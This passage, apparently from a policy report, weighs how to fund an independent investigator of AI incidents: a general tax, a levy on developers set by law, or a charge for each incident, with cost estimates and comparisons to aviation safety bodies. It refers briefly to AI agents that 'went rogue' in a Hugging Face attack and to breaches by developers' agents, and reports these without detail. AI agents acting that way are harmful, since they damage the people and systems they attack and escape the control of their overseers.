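The formula leaves out help for other countries. When NTSB staff travel to support a foreign investigation, the agency spends the equivalent of roughly 150 days of an investigator's work. Ten such cases a year would require seven or eight more investigators, and an American AI body could easily have ten, because the largest developers are in the United States.

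### Who should pay

In 2017–18 the ATSB had 109 staff, of whom 53 were investigators. At the same ratio, a body with 45 AI investigators would need about 93 staff. At the Chemical Safety Board's cost per employee, it would cost roughly US$27 million a year. Computing for ten grave cases, at the list price of the credits METR and Redwood used, would bring the total to US$31 million. The money could come from general taxation, a levy on developers or a charge for each incident.

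Funding the investigator through taxation makes it most independent of developers, because they have no say in its budget. Reporting also costs developers nothing extra, so their incentive to report doesn't change. But politicians can cut the budget of an investigator they dislike, as the repeated attempts to close the Chemical Safety Board show. Even friendly governments may let a budget stagnate. The ATSB expects to work in a "constrained fiscal environment" this year, according to its *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, noted that the NTSB's staffing had stayed about the same for 20 years while transport grew. Most of the NTSB's budget pays for staff, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, so a cut soon means fewer investigators.

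Annual budgets also respond slowly to a bad year for accidents. *Safety in the Skies* (RAND, 2000) found that a few prominent airline accidents had stretched the NTSB to its limit. In 2017, Australia gave the ATSB an extra A$11.9 million over five years, partly to rebuild its workforce, but new recruits still needed at least a year of training.

A levy would provide steadier funding if the law fixed its formula. Six large developers could cover the US$31 million by paying an average of about US$5 million each, perhaps with shares based on revenue or the computing power they use for training. INPO shows that an industry can fund a safety body for decades, but also that the body may come to depend on the companies it inspects. For AI, the tax authority should collect the money, and developers should have no vote on how the investigator spends it. Developers would still lobby for a lower rate,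 and a threat by one of them to move abroad could have some influence because only a few companies would pay most of the levy.

The levy would have to be the same for a developer that reported 50 incidents and one that reported none. Otherwise it would work like a charge for each reported incident.

Charging for incidents seems fair because the company that caused the incident pays for the investigation. Dividing US$27 million by the 9,030 days gives about US$3,000 a day, so a grave case would cost the developer US$1.8 million and a review US$45,000. A large developer would hardly notice these sums and would worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity. But a start-up might hesitate to report an incident, and any developer would have another reason to describe a serious incident as minor.

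This matters more for AI than for aviation, because often only the developer knows what its agents did. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not be sure while reporting remained voluntary, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Penalizing developers for reporting incidents would increase that uncertainty.

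The charge would also weaken independence, because an investigator that earned money from each case would have a reason to open more cases and prolong them. One that depended on a developer's goodwill might instead avoid opening cases or close them early. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR's work relied on good relations with developers, even though METR took no payment.

A penalty for failing to report would give developers a better incentive to report, provided the money went to the treasury rather than the investigator. OpenAI and Anthropic might not object to the duty to report. According to Computertrends, both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring developers to report breaches by their agents. Such a law would also apply to competitors that have so far disclosed nothing.

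A levy set by law therefore seems the best source for the regular budget. Taxes could fund the reserve, because a levy collected once a year would not grow in a month with three grave incidents.
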